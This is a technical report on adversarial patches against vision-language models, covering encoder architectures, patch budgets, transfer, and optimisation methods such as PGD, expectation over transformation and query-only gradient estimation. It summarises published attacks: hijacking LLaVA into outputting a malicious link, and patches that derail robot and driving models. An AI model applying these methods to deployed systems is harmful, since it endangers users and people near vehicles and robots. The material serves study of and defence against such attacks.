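# Adversarial patches against multimodal models: why they transfer poorly and when they succeed

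## How multimodal models read images and what an adversarial perturbation is

An adversarial patch is a region of an image that an attacker fills with computed pixels to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output or one the attacker chose in advance. It can be a printed sticker on a road sign or a banner on a web page. Patches are one kind of adversarial perturbation, which is a change to an input that alters a trained network's output. These changes are often too faint for a person to notice. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in image classifiers in 2013, and researchers have since found it in many kinds of image models.

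Multimodal models take images as well as text. This report is mainly about vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image and a text prompt and produce text. The literature also covers CLIP-type models, which only score how well an image and a text match, and vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and an instruction into robot actions.

### From pixels to words

Most open VLMs chain three networks. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, write the whole model in one line:

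y = L(M(f(I)), T)

The vision encoder f turns the image I into a list of vectors. The connector M converts those vectors into the format that the language model L uses for words. The language model then produces the answer y from these converted vectors and the text prompt T.

Gemma 3, an open model that Google released in 2025, shows how a multimodal model reads an image. The figures here come from *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). The software scales every image to 896 by 896 pixels and divides it into a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 squares, each 14 by 14 pixels. (Engineers also call these squares patches, but here "patch" always means the attacker's region.) The encoder, a network of about 417 million parameters called SigLIP, computes one vector per square. Its layers use attention, in which each vector takes in a weighted average of the others, so the vector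 for a square of sky also depends on the dog in the corner. The model then averages the vectors in blocks of four by four, which leaves 256, and a linear projection (one matrix multiplication) brings each to the language model's width. These 256 vectors, called visual tokens, each represent an area of 56 by 56 pixels. The language model processes them in one sequence with the words of the prompt.

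Resizing every picture to one size loses detail in large ones, so some designs cut the picture into tiles. The models in *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) take up to 12 tiles of 384 by 384 pixels plus a thumbnail of the whole picture. They use 243 visual tokens for each, so a large photograph can take up more than 3,000. Other designs keep the picture at its own resolution and let the number of tokens vary. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL does this. Its connector merges each two-by-two block of encoder vectors into one visual token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) gives the area each of these tokens covers as 32 by 32 pixels.

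These choices affect how many visual tokens a patch covers and whether it stays in one piece. If a square sticker is 200 pixels wide in a 2,000 by 2,000 photograph, Gemma 3 shrinks it to about 90 pixels wide, the area of fewer than three visual tokens. Qwen3-VL at full resolution keeps it at 200 pixels, the area of about 39 tokens. A tiled model may split the sticker between tiles.

Connectors also vary. LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM that many attack papers use, has a small two-layer network between the encoder and the language model. *VIB-Probe* (2026) describes MiniGPT-4 as having a Q-Former before its projection layer. A Q-Former is a module in which a fixed set of learned query vectors collects information from the encoder's output through cross-attention (attention from one set of vectors to another). Flamingo, an early VLM from DeepMind, has cross-attention layers inside the language model.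 Qwen3-VL uses a two-layer connector but also takes vectors from three depths of the encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model, so a perturbed image reaches the language model by several routes.

### What different products share

The encoder is the part that developers most often use ready-made. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) combined 70 encoders with three language models to build 210 working VLMs. They kept the encoders' weights frozen and trained the connector first, then the connector and the language model together.

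The commonest source of encoders is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI published in 2021, and its variants. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that produce vectors in the same space. Training takes a batch of images with their captions and pulls each image towards its own caption and away from the others. For image i with vector uᵢ and caption vector vᵢ, the image half of the loss is

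−log [ exp(sim(uᵢ, vᵢ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(uᵢ, vₖ)/τ) ]

where sim measures similarity, k runs over all captions in the batch and τ is a learned scale. The text half is the mirror image. SigLIP keeps the idea and replaces this loss with one that judges each image-caption pair separately.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, list Flamingo, LLaVA, BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 among the VLMs that use CLIP image encoders. Most newer models, including Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL and Kuaishou's Keye-VL 1.5, have moved to SigLIP, a related type of encoder. An attacker who downloads a public CLIP or SigLIP encoder may therefore have an exact or close copy of the target model's image encoder.

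How similar encoders with a shared ancestor remain depends on how developers train them afterward. Gemma 3 keeps its SigLIP encoder frozen, while the developers of InternVL3, another open VLM, adapted its encoder through joint training, as *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) notes. The Qwen team starts from SigLIP-2 and then trains every part of the model, including the encoder, on about 2.1 trillion tokens over three stages. After that much training, encoders with a shared ancestor may no longer respond similarly to the same pixels.

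Some recent models drop the shared part. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 has no vision encoder. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), it replaces the 550-million-parameter encoder of the larger versions with a single matrix multiplication, which converts squares of 48 by 48 raw pixels into input for the language model. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes an open model whose image component was trained only to reconstruct pixels, without captions. It turns a picture of 512 by 512 pixels into 1,024 discrete codes, which the language model handles as extra entries in its vocabulary. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a closed product uses the shared part. Google, for example, does not disclose Gemini's architecture.

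### Perturbations as an optimisation problem

Write F for the whole VLM, I for the clean image, T for the prompt and y* for the text that the attacker wants. The attacker looks for a change δ that solves

minimise loss(F(I + δ, T), y*) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The loss is the one developers use in training, the negative log-probability of the words in y*, so a low loss means the model is likely to produce exactly that text. The norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. With ε = 16/255, a common setting, no colour value changes by more than 16 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. This is a pixel-wise perturbation, which may change every pixel, but only slightly. A patch changes only the pixels inside a limited region, but it can set them to any value.

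In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the output y* that the model should produce. In an untargeted attack, the attacker accepts any wrong output and instead maximises the loss against the model's normal answer. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) gives both forms for inputs of any kind, including audio and text.

The usual method of solution is projected gradient descent (PGD). Training a network means computing how the loss changes with each weight. The same calculation, carried one stage further back, shows how it changes with each pixel. PGD uses that in a loop:

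1. Start from the clean image.
2. Run the image and the prompt through the model, compute the loss, and compute its gradient with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed step, for example 1/255, in the direction that lowers the loss. Only the sign of the gradient counts.
4. Project: clip any value that has moved further than ε from the original back to the limit.
5. Repeat, typically for hundreds or thousands of rounds.

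For a patch, step 4 restores the pixels outside the region and leaves those inside alone, as long as they remain valid colours.

The attacker can also leave out the language model and maximise the distance between the encoder's output for the changed image, f(I + δ), and its output for the clean one, f(I). This needs no prompt and far less computing, but a disturbed encoder output does not guarantee a wrong answer from the full model.

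### Access to the model

PGD needs gradients, and computing them requires the model's weights. An attacker who has the weights has white-box access. Everything short of that counts as black-box here, whether the attacker can query the model and observe its outputs or has no contact with it. In the hard-label case, a black-box attacker sees only the final text, without probabilities, which is roughly what an ordinary chatbot user sees. Of 65 studies whose experimental conditions Jain and colleagues tabulated, 36 assumed black-box access, 16 white-box, 4 partial access and 9 a mixture.

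An attacker without access to the victim model's gradients can try many small changes to the image and observe how the output changes. The attacker can also run PGD on a model they do have, called the surrogate, and use the result on the victim. The surrogate need not be a complete VLM. Zhang and colleagues use a public CLIP encoder and send the victim no queries during the optimisation. The perturbation then has to disturb the victim's encoder, which may differ from the surrogate, and the disturbance must still change the answer after passing through the connector and the language model. Huang and colleagues class a test as white-box when the attack uses several surrogates at once and the victim is one of them. It is worth checking whether other papers that report transfer do the same.

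### Four meanings of "transfer"

The basic recipe optimizes a perturbation for one image, one prompt and one model. Papers use "transfer" and "universal" when a perturbation still works after any of several changes to these conditions.

An adversarial perturbation can generalise in four ways. The first is across images, where one δ works when added to any photograph. This is the older sense of a universal perturbation and the one that Huang and colleagues use. The second is across prompts. *VisInject* (2026) uses "universal" for a single altered image that the attacker optimises once and reuses across queries. The third, generalisation across positions, matters mainly for patches, because a sticker's place in the frame varies between photographs. Attackers prepare for this by averaging the loss over random placements, sizes and angles (expectation over transformation, EOT). The fourth is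 across models, which is what "transfer" means below unless otherwise qualified.

One paper may test several of these under one name. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests a "universal" patch, made for LLaVA on one dataset, on two other datasets, still using LLaVA. In a separate experiment, it tests patches made for one model on three others.

Transfer across prompts is the least familiar of the four kinds, and the main study of it also shows that one kind of transfer implies little about another. In *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to make an image that would cause a VLM to answer "unknown" to any question. They used pixel-wise perturbations with ε = 16/255 and counted only exact matches with the target as successes. On OpenFlamingo-9B, an open reimplementation of Flamingo, a perturbation optimised with one prompt succeeded in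 22% of trials with other prompts. Optimising over ten prompts raised the success rate to 62%, but using 100 prompts brought no further improvement (60%).

Their own method, CroPA, adds an opponent. While the image perturbation lowers the loss, a second perturbation, on the prompt's vectors inside the model, raises it:

min over δ_image, max over δ_prompt, of loss(F(I + δ_image, T + δ_prompt), y*)

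The image perturbation thus has to work against prompts that resist it, including some that match no ordinary sentence. The attacker removes the prompt perturbation before testing. With ten prompts, CroPA had a 74% success rate overall, with 98% on questions specific to the image but 34% on requests for a caption.

Luo and colleagues then changed the image or the model as well as the prompt. With new prompts and new images, success fell to nearly zero. With new prompts and a new model, it was 8% from BLIP-2 to InstructBLIP and 6% in the other direction, even though InstructBLIP builds on BLIP-2, and nearly zero between models of clearly different design. The researchers had not optimised for transfer across images or models, and they point out that known methods for both could be added to theirs. The results therefore don't prove that such transfer is impossible, but they do show that an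 attack that works across prompts won't necessarily work across images or models.

### The puzzle about patches

An attacker who can edit an image file can alter every pixel, but in many settings the attacker lacks that access. Someone who wants to mislead a robot, a car or a program that works from screenshots may control only a sticker, a billboard or an advertisement in one corner of the screen. A patch suits these settings because it changes only part of the image. It also has to work under conditions that the attacker cannot fix in advance, so it usually needs several of the four kinds of generalisation at once.

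Yet the reported success of patches is often low. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) introduces HardPatch, an attack that places small patches on the most sensitive parts of an image. Using the same patches for all images was "much more difficult" than choosing them for each image, because the sensitive parts are in different places. It also took more patches.

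A patch can score low because the model resists patches or because the patch was badly made. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), for example, optimises universal patches on one robot model, OpenVLA-7B, and tests them on a related one, OpenVLA-oft-w. Without a patch, OpenVLA-oft-w completed 98.25% of its tasks in simulation. With patches from three earlier methods, it still completed on average between 41.25% and 69.25% in simulation and between 65% and 91.25% in the physical setting, so it might seem fairly robust from these results alone. A patch from the paper's own method reduced completion to 5.75% in simulation and 40.25% in the physical setting.

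## What counts as a patch, and how its budget compares with pixel-wise noise

Every attack works under a limit on what the attacker may change, which researchers call its budget. For a patch, the limit is a region. Write x for the clean image, with colour values running from 0 to 1, and x′ for the image after the attack. The mask m has the value 1 at every pixel inside the region and 0 everywhere else, and p holds the attacker's pixels. The patched image is

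x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Outside the region the second term is zero and the photograph stays as it was. Inside it the photograph disappears and p takes its place, in any colours the attacker likes. Because p replaces what was there instead of adding to it, the attacker can put the same p on any image, as with a real sticker.

Pixel-wise noise has no mask. Its limit, as before, is |x′ − x| ≤ ε for every colour value.

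### Why neither constraint is the stricter one

*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a study of attacks on image classifiers, treats a constraint as the set of all perturbations the attacker may use. If one set lies inside another, the best attack from the larger set is at least as good as the best from the smaller one, so an attack's lower score under the smaller set may only reflect the tighter limit.

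The set of images a patch can produce and the set allowed under a pixel-wise noise limit overlap, but neither contains the other. With a noise limit of ε = 8/255, an attacker can brighten every pixel of a plain mid-grey image by 8/255, but no patch smaller than the whole image can do this. A patch can turn a small square of the same image black, which changes those pixels by about 16 times the noise limit. An image is in both sets only if it differs from the original solely inside the patch region and by no more than ε at any pixel.

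So patch tests and noise tests measure different kinds of robustness, and a patch test is not simply a harder noise test. A model could in principle resist every patch of a given size and still fail under faint noise, or resist the noise and still fail under a patch.

### The budgets in numbers

The table gives the largest possible change under five constraints for a mid-grey image of 224 by 224 pixels. The last column is based on ViT-L/14, the CLIP encoder in several LLaVA models, which divides such an image into 256 squares of 14 by 14 pixels and turns each into one token.

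| Perturbation | Pixels changed | Largest change to one value | Sum of all changes | Euclidean length | Tokens touched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, ε = 8/255 | 50,176 (100%) | 0.03 | 4,722 | 12.2 | 256 |
| 60-pixel square, any colours | 3,600 (7.2%) | 0.5 | 5,400 | 52.0 | 25 to 36 |
| 60-pixel square, ε = 8/255 | 3,600 (7.2%) | 0.03 | 339 | 3.3 | 25 to 36 |
| Frame 2 pixels wide, any colours | 1,776 (3.5%) | 0.5 | 2,664 | 36.5 | 60 |
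| 500 scattered pixels, any colours | 500 (1.0%) | 0.5 | 750 | 19.4 | up to 256 |

Euclidean length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 colour values, so noise that changes each by 8/255 has length √150,528 × 8/255, or about 12.2. The square has 10,800 values. Over a mid-grey background, each can change by up to 0.5, so the length can reach √10,800 × 0.5, or about 52. Over a black or white background, each could change by up to 1, and the length could reach about 104.

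Which budget is larger therefore depends on the measure. Noise changes 14 times as many pixels, while the square can change each value 16 times as far, so the total change is nearly equal. Euclidean length gives large changes more weight, which makes the square's budget more than four times as large. A square only 14 pixels wide, the size of a single token, can match the Euclidean length of the noise over the whole image.

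The comparison reverses when we count tokens. Each 60-pixel side of the patch overlaps five or six of the encoder's squares, depending on where it starts, so the patch directly changes 25 to 36 of the 256 tokens, while the noise changes all of them. Attention then spreads the patch's effect to other tokens.

These measures show that a "small patch" and "faint noise" are small in different senses, and that no single number makes the two budgets equal. They don't predict how much the model's answer will change.

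### Hard cases

Researchers use the word "patch" for several kinds of perturbation, and some of them are closer to noise than to a sticker.

A patch attack can also limit how much each pixel in its region may change. *PhysPatch* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2025), an attack on driving systems, starts from the mask formula but also keeps every pixel in the region within 16/255 of the photograph. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) had earlier combined the two kinds of limit for scattered pixels on image classifiers. An attack limited in both ways is more constrained than whole-image noise at the same ε, because the noise attack can make every change the region attack can. A viewer would notice little, but the attacker has to know what the patch will cover. Because p must stay close to x, a printed patch has to reproduce the surface beneath it, and the same p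 won't fit a different scene.

A perturbation can also consist of several pieces. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) distinguishes unstructured perturbations, whose budget is a number of pixels, from structured ones, whose budget is a number of groups of pixels. HardPatch, described above, is closer to the structured kind because it replaces whole squares one after another until the model's answer changes. It divides every image into the same number of squares, so the squares are larger in higher-resolution images. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* concedes that a viewer may notice the altered squares but argues that they spoil less of the image than noise does, particularly when the attacker sees only the model's text and needs stronger noise to succeed.

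*Sparse Adversarial Patch Attack and Robustness Evaluation Algorithm for Vision-Language Models* uses the word "patch" most loosely. Its attack changes isolated pixels, less than 1% of the image, in areas that don't attract attention, to avoid detectors that look for dense blocks of altered pixels. Gradient descent can't directly minimise the number of changed pixels because it is discrete, so the attack minimises a smooth approximation. It also uses a mask based on cross-attention to keep the number low. The paper reports high success on LLaVA and BLIP-2 but calls the experiments preliminary.

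The mask formula still describes this attack, because m can be 1 at any set of pixels. Unlike a sticker, though, 500 separate pixels can't practically be attached to a road sign, so the attacker has to edit the image file, as with pixel-wise noise. The pixels can also reach far more tokens than a solid square of equal area. Changing 1% of the pixels in a 224 by 224 image allows about two pixels per token, while a 22 by 22 square of the same area touches between four and nine tokens.

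Botocan, Meier and Dolamic (2024), in *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models*, tested whether the arrangement of changed pixels matters when their number stays the same. They changed 4, 9 or 16 pixels, either scattered or joined in a line or square, and attacked four CLIP-type models with 100 images each. The attack used no gradients, only an evolutionary search guided by the models' class probabilities, with up to 30,000 queries per image.

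With 16 pixels, scattered points made CLIP ViT-B/32 choose the attacker's label for about 68% of images, while a four-by-four square did so for about 50%. The researchers suggest that scattered points do better because they disturb more tokens. This encoder has only 49 tokens. Sixteen scattered pixels can touch 16 of them, while the square touches at most four. On ALIGN, the square did better than the scattered points, with 74% success. ALIGN's convolutional encoder runs small filters over neighbouring pixels instead of cutting the image into tokens.

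A solid square is one of the arrangements the scattered attack allows, so the best scattered perturbation can't be worse than the best square. When the scattered attack scores lower, its search has failed to find that best perturbation. The token explanation may well be right for CLIP, but the ALIGN result also reflects how much easier it is to search for one position than for 16.

A frame around the image is a patch whose position is fixed in advance, so the attacker chooses only the colours and perhaps the width. A viewer will probably notice the frame but may take it for decoration, since it doesn't cover the subject of the picture. Croce and colleagues attacked classifiers with frames two pixels wide. On the encoder in the table, such a frame touches all 60 tokens along the edge, while a square of about the same area, 42 pixels wide, touches between 9 and 16.

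A sticker with readable text raises a different difficulty, because the model can read the word as a person does, so the pixels may need no optimisation. *Attacks on Multimodal Models* (Iablochnikov and Rogachev, 2024) uses "patch" for optimised squares, plain text and frames. As a control, Iablochnikov and Rogachev pasted an ordinary picture of a cake onto photographs as a 64-pixel square. CLIP ViT-B/16 then ranked "cake" first for 17.5% of the photographs and among the top five labels for 74.8%, compared with 81.1% and 90.8% for an optimised patch of the same size. By the top-five measure, most of the effect therefore came from showing the model something that looks like a cake.

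In this report, a plain word or an ordinary picture doesn't count as an adversarial patch, although it satisfies the formula. The distinction isn't sharp, because optimisation often produces similar content. For example, Iablochnikov and Rogachev found legible fragments of the target label in their optimised patches.

An attacker using a physical patch controls what is printed, but not the camera, the light or the distance. Liu, Chen and Hu, in *Spatial-Spectral Homogeneous Attacks on Physical-World Large Vision-Language Models*, designed a patch for both physical and digital use. A patch on a billboard is visible, but people expect billboards to carry strange pictures. The share of the camera's view it fills also changes with distance. A billboard that fills 3% of a car's view fills about 12% when the car has halved the distance, so an attack may fail in one frame and work in a later one.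 Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, tested physically realisable patches on three driving models in a simulator and saw model failures that lasted several frames.

An attacker who places a patch in a region of a screenshot, such as an advertisement on a web page, controls its pixels exactly because the patch doesn't have to be printed and photographed. The attacker doesn't control the rest of the screen, and scrolling can move the patch. A user who looks at the page would see a block of odd colours unless the attacker also limits the patch's amplitude, but there may be nobody looking if a program is browsing on the user's behalf.

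### Comparing two scores

A comparison of two success rates should account for how large the region was, whether its pixels could take any value, whether its position was fixed, and whether one perturbation had to work on many images. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024) show how much these conditions matter. They attacked LLaVA-13B to make it reply to any instruction with one exact sentence containing a malicious link, and tested each attack on 1,000 instructions they had not used in the optimisation.

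Whether patches or pixel-wise noise seem stronger depends on which budgets are compared. In the same experiment, noise with ε = 8/255 succeeded in 99% of trials and a 60-pixel square in a fixed position succeeded in 95%, but neither the faintest noise, with ε = 2/255, nor a 40-pixel square ever succeeded. Comparing the 60-pixel square with the faintest noise would make patches seem far stronger, while comparing the 40-pixel square with noise at ε = 8/255 would suggest the opposite.

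Position mattered as much as size. When Bailey and colleagues placed the square at random, a 120-pixel patch had no success, although it covered four times the area of the fixed one that had reached a 95% success rate. They needed a 160-pixel patch, which covered 51% of the image, to reach 98%.

A patch's area in pixels can mislead if the paper doesn't say whether it was measured before or after the image was resized. Botocan and colleagues changed the image after resizing it for the model, so their 16 pixels are 16 pixels of the encoder's input. Iablochnikov and Rogachev pasted their squares onto the original photographs. A square 64 pixels wide covers 6.8% of a 300 by 200 pixel photograph but only 0.4% of a 1,200 by 800 one, and resizing shrinks the square along with the rest of the photograph.

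Bailey and colleagues made each altered image work with many instructions, but they did not require one patch to work on many different pictures. *When Robots Obey the Patch* required its universal patches to do so, at random positions and within a stated limit on area.

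## How universal patches are optimised

*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) set the goal of making one patch that works on any picture, wherever it sits in the frame. The patch was meant to be a sticker that anyone could print and place beside any object to make an image classifier output "toaster". Most universal patches since then have come from solving a version of the same optimisation problem. They differ in the loss and in how the attacker works out which way to change the pixels.

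### The toaster sticker

Brown and colleagues attacked five classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Such a network gives a probability for each category and produces no text. They looked for the patch p that maximises

E over x, l, t of [ log P(toaster | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

Here A rotates and rescales the patch according to t, then pastes it onto photograph x at location l. E is the average over random photographs, locations and transformations.

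The experiment compared three optimised patches with a plain picture of a toaster. One patch was optimised on a single classifier and another on all five, and each was tested on the classifiers used to optimise it. The third was optimised on four classifiers and tested on the fifth. At every patch size, the patches and the toaster picture were each pasted at random locations on 400 test photographs. The optimised patches were far more effective than the toaster picture, but they had to be much larger than a perturbation made for one known photograph. An earlier attack had fooled a classifier on most 32 by 32 pixel pictures by changing a single pixel, but it computed that pixel separately for each picture and counted any wrong label as a success.

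The researchers also printed the patch as a sticker. VGG16, one of the five classifiers, classified a photograph of a table as a banana with 97% confidence, and as a toaster with 99% confidence once the sticker was on the table. The sticker had some effect on a phone app that they had not used in the optimisation, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. They had not optimised the colours for printing, which they thought might explain the weaker result.

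*ImageNet-Patch* (2022), a benchmark of ready-made patches for classifiers, credits Brown and colleagues with the first universal patch attack. Their results are too old to show how today's models would perform. They thought the patch worked because a photograph may contain several objects but has only one correct label, so the network learns to detect the most salient object, and the patch is more salient than any real one. On a network that labels each object separately, they expected a toaster patch to be labelled as a toaster without changing the labels of other objects. A VLM isn't limited to one label either. If the patch is next to a banana, the VLM's answer can mention both a toaster and a banana, so an attacker who wants one particular answer has to suppress the banana as well.

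### The optimisation loop

Attacks on VLMs replace the toaster label with text and add the prompt to the things that vary:

minimise over p: E over x, T, l, t of [ loss(F(A(p, x, l, t), T), y*) ]

As before, F is the model, T the prompt and y* the text that the attacker wants. Nobody can compute this average over all photographs and prompts, so attackers estimate it from small random samples:

1. Draw a few images from a training pool and a prompt for each.
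2. Draw a position for the patch and, if the attack needs them, a size, an angle and a change of lighting.
3. Paste the patch onto each image.
4. Run the model and compute the loss for each patched image.
5. Average the losses and work out how the average changes with every colour value in the patch.
6. Move those values a small step in the direction that lowers the average, and clip any that are no longer valid colours.
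7. Repeat with new draws.

The gradient can pass back through the pasting in step 3 because rotating and resizing make each pasted pixel a weighted average of patch pixels. Instead of clipping pixels to keep them in range, *VisInject* expresses each one as 0.5 + γ tanh(z) and optimises z, which can take any value. It does this for a whole image, but the same substitution works for a patch.

*Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) optimises a patch of 50 by 50 pixels on a 224 by 224 image, about 5% of the area. Each update draws eight random positions and pastes the patch at each one on a batch of four camera frames, giving 32 patched frames. Training pools can be fairly small. *Sample-agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2024) uses 1,000 photographs with their captions for each of its universal patches.

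### What averaging does to the pattern

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced this averaging over transformations (EOT) for a single image or object in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). They altered each of 1,000 photographs so that the classifier, Inception-v3, would assign it a randomly chosen target class, then tested each under 1,000 random combinations of shift, rotation, rescaling, brightness and noise. On average, Inception-v3 assigned the target class to 96.4% of these views. They also 3D-printed a turtle that the same network classified as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from different sides. Brown and colleagues added averaging over images.

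Averaging gradients over placements makes it harder for the optimisation to use fine patterns. Suppose that in one placement the gradient would add vertical stripes that repeat every four pixels, and that these stripes stay fixed to the image when the patch moves. If the patch moves two pixels sideways, the gradient would lighten the parts of the patch it had darkened. Fernandez and colleagues' driving patches, described earlier, allow for shifts of up to five pixels each way. Averaged over those 11 horizontal positions, the stripes keep about 9% of their strength, while a pattern that repeats every 100 pixels keeps 98%. Rescaling and camera blur also remove fine detail first.

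The remaining gradient favours broad shapes, as well as features that the network detects wherever they occur, since a trained network responds to an object in many positions and sizes. This would explain why optimised patches often look a little like their targets. Consistent with this, Athalye and colleagues found that when the network did not classify the turtle as a rifle, its most common answers were "revolver" and "holster", so the texture seems to have carried general features associated with guns.

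Athalye and colleagues found that withstanding a wider range of transformations requires a larger perturbation. For example, resisting rotations of up to 30 degrees requires a smaller perturbation than resisting rotation, shifts and rescaling together. A patch that may already use any colour can grow only in area, which is consistent with Bailey and colleagues needing much larger squares once the position was random. EOT does not guarantee robustness outside the range that the attacker chose, and for some ranges no solution exists.

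### What the loss rewards

The loss decides what a low score on the training images means. Attackers on VLMs mainly use four kinds.

| Loss | What the attacker needs | What it can achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-probability of an exact text | The weights of a whole VLM | The model writes the chosen text | Expensive, and fitted to one model's wording |
| Distance to the embedding of a target image or text | An encoder | The encoder's output resembles the target | The answer may still differ |
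| Distance from the clean image's features, which the attacker maximises | An encoder | A wrong or vague answer | The attacker can't choose the answer |
| Share of attention that falls on the patch | The model's attention weights | The patch outweighs the rest of the picture | Attention alone doesn't fix the answer |

The exact-text loss is the only one of the four that directly rewards a particular sentence. Bailey and colleagues used it to target a sentence containing a malicious link. This loss is hard to minimise because the patch must make every word likely after many prompts and on many pictures.

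An embedding loss is 1 − cos(f(x′), e*), where x′ is the patched image, f the encoder and e* the vector of the target. It is 0 when the two vectors point the same way. Any image encoder works if the target is an image, but a target phrase requires a CLIP-type model. The optimisation doesn't use the language model, so this loss can't control how the answer is phrased.

Maximising the distance from clean features needs no target, but part of that distance comes from covering up the picture. A grey square over a dog's face also changes the encoder's output, so a patch of the same size with random pixels is a useful control. An attention loss makes the model weigh the patch heavily but does not determine what the patch conveys, so it works best alongside another loss. *When Robots Obey the Patch* combines attention and feature losses.

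An attacker who sees only answers can use none of these directly. The substitute is to compare the answer y with the wanted text y* through a separate text encoder g:

J = 1 − cos(g(y), g(y*))

Patches against robots can be optimised directly for their effect on the robot's behaviour. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) wraps a patch around a ball in the robot's workspace and scores it by whether the task fails, how far the robot's path and individual actions deviate from normal, and how natural the patch looks. Brown and colleagues had earlier controlled appearance differently, by fitting a patch to a tie-dye pattern with a peace-sign outline, and the patch kept much of its effect.

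### Where the update comes from

Step 5 of the loop requires a direction in which to change each colour value. An attacker with the weights of the whole VLM can compute these directions with one forward and one backward pass per patched image. The exact-text loss requires these passes, and they must run through the language model, which is far larger than the encoder in most VLMs.

For the two losses that compare encoder outputs, the attacker can compute gradients through the encoder alone, which takes less computation and so allows more images and patch positions per step. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* takes an intermediate approach and computes gradients through the public VLM from which developers built the robot model.

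Without any weights, the attacker has to estimate the direction from queries. Natural evolution strategies (NES) do this by trial. The attacker takes the current patch θ, draws a random pattern εᵢ of the same size, and makes two candidates, θ + σεᵢ and θ − σεᵢ, where σ sets how strong the change is. The model then processes an image with each candidate, and the attacker computes both losses. If the first candidate's loss is lower, the patch should move towards εᵢ, and otherwise away from it. Over N patterns the estimated gradient is proportional to

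Σᵢ [ J(θ + σεᵢ) − J(θ − σεᵢ) ] εᵢ

and the patch moves against it. A pair contributes nothing if both candidates produce the same answer, which can easily happen when the model's output is a sentence and the change to the patch is small.

Fernandez and colleagues optimised their driving patches this way. Their loss used CLIP's text encoder to compare the model's answer with a target such as "The driver should turn right to exit the highway". They ran 150 rounds with 20 random patterns per round and two candidates per pattern, and they report the product, 6,000, as the approximate number of queries per patch. But they also averaged each candidate's loss over five random versions with slightly different position, brightness and contrast. If each version needs its own query, the run takes 30,000 queries, and 6,000 is only the number of candidates. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in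 Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the same three driving models, describes the same settings and again gives roughly 6,000.

Even 30,000 queries give only a rough estimate of the gradient. The smaller of the two driving patches is 512 by 512 pixels, so it has 786,432 colour values, but each round tests only 20 directions. If the directions are random, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is about √(20/786,432), or 0.005, so each step is almost at right angles to the best one. The steps can still add up over many rounds because each points slightly in the right direction. The robot attack has access to the model's weights, so it can use 32 patched frames to compute the gradient of the sampled loss with respect to all 7,500 colour values of its patch.

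### A universal patch learned from answers alone

In *Pandora's Box*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) combined the hardest of these conditions. They sought a single patch that would make a VLM answer "Unknown" to any prompt about any picture, with access only to the model's text output. They attacked LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4, Flamingo and BLIP-2. *Pandora's Box* had already worked under this hard-label restriction when *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* presented HardPatch as the first hard-label attack on VLMs.

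The method uses the loss J given above, with Sentence-BERT, a small network that turns sentences into vectors, as the text encoder g. Liu and colleagues call this encoder the judge. With it, an answer such as "I don't know" gets a partial score, whereas a test for the exact word would return zero almost every time and leave the search without guidance.

The attack first spends part of its queries on a random search. It tries positions together with random noise patterns and keeps the pair whose answers come closest to "Unknown". The position then stays the same for all images. Next, in each round, it adds several slight random noises δᵢ to the patch and queries the model with each. A trial counts as +1 if the answers' average similarity to the target exceeds 0.55, and as −1 if it doesn't. Write sᵢ for this sign and s̄ for the average sign over the trials. When some trials succeed and others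 fail, the direction of the update is

average of (sᵢ − s̄) δᵢ

which points towards the noises that succeeded and away from those that failed. If every trial succeeds, the patch moves along the average noise. If every trial fails, it moves the opposite way, but the opposite of an average of random noises is itself random. The starting search therefore matters a great deal, since the estimate carries little information until some trials pass the threshold. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* avoids this by asking only whether a noise brings the answer closer to the target than the current patch does, though it makes a separate set of patches for each image.

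Finally, the update is multiplied by a weight that depends on Δs̄, the change in s̄ since the previous round. If Δs̄ is positive, the weight is exp(Δs̄), or a fifth of that when every trial succeeds. Otherwise it is ln(Δs̄ + 3). An improvement of 0.5 usually gives a weight of 1.65, and a fall of 1 gives 0.69. Liu and colleagues describe this as enlarging helpful directions, but in their formulas the weight multiplies a direction already scaled to length one. It therefore changes the length of the step, and the patch generally moves further after a round that went well.

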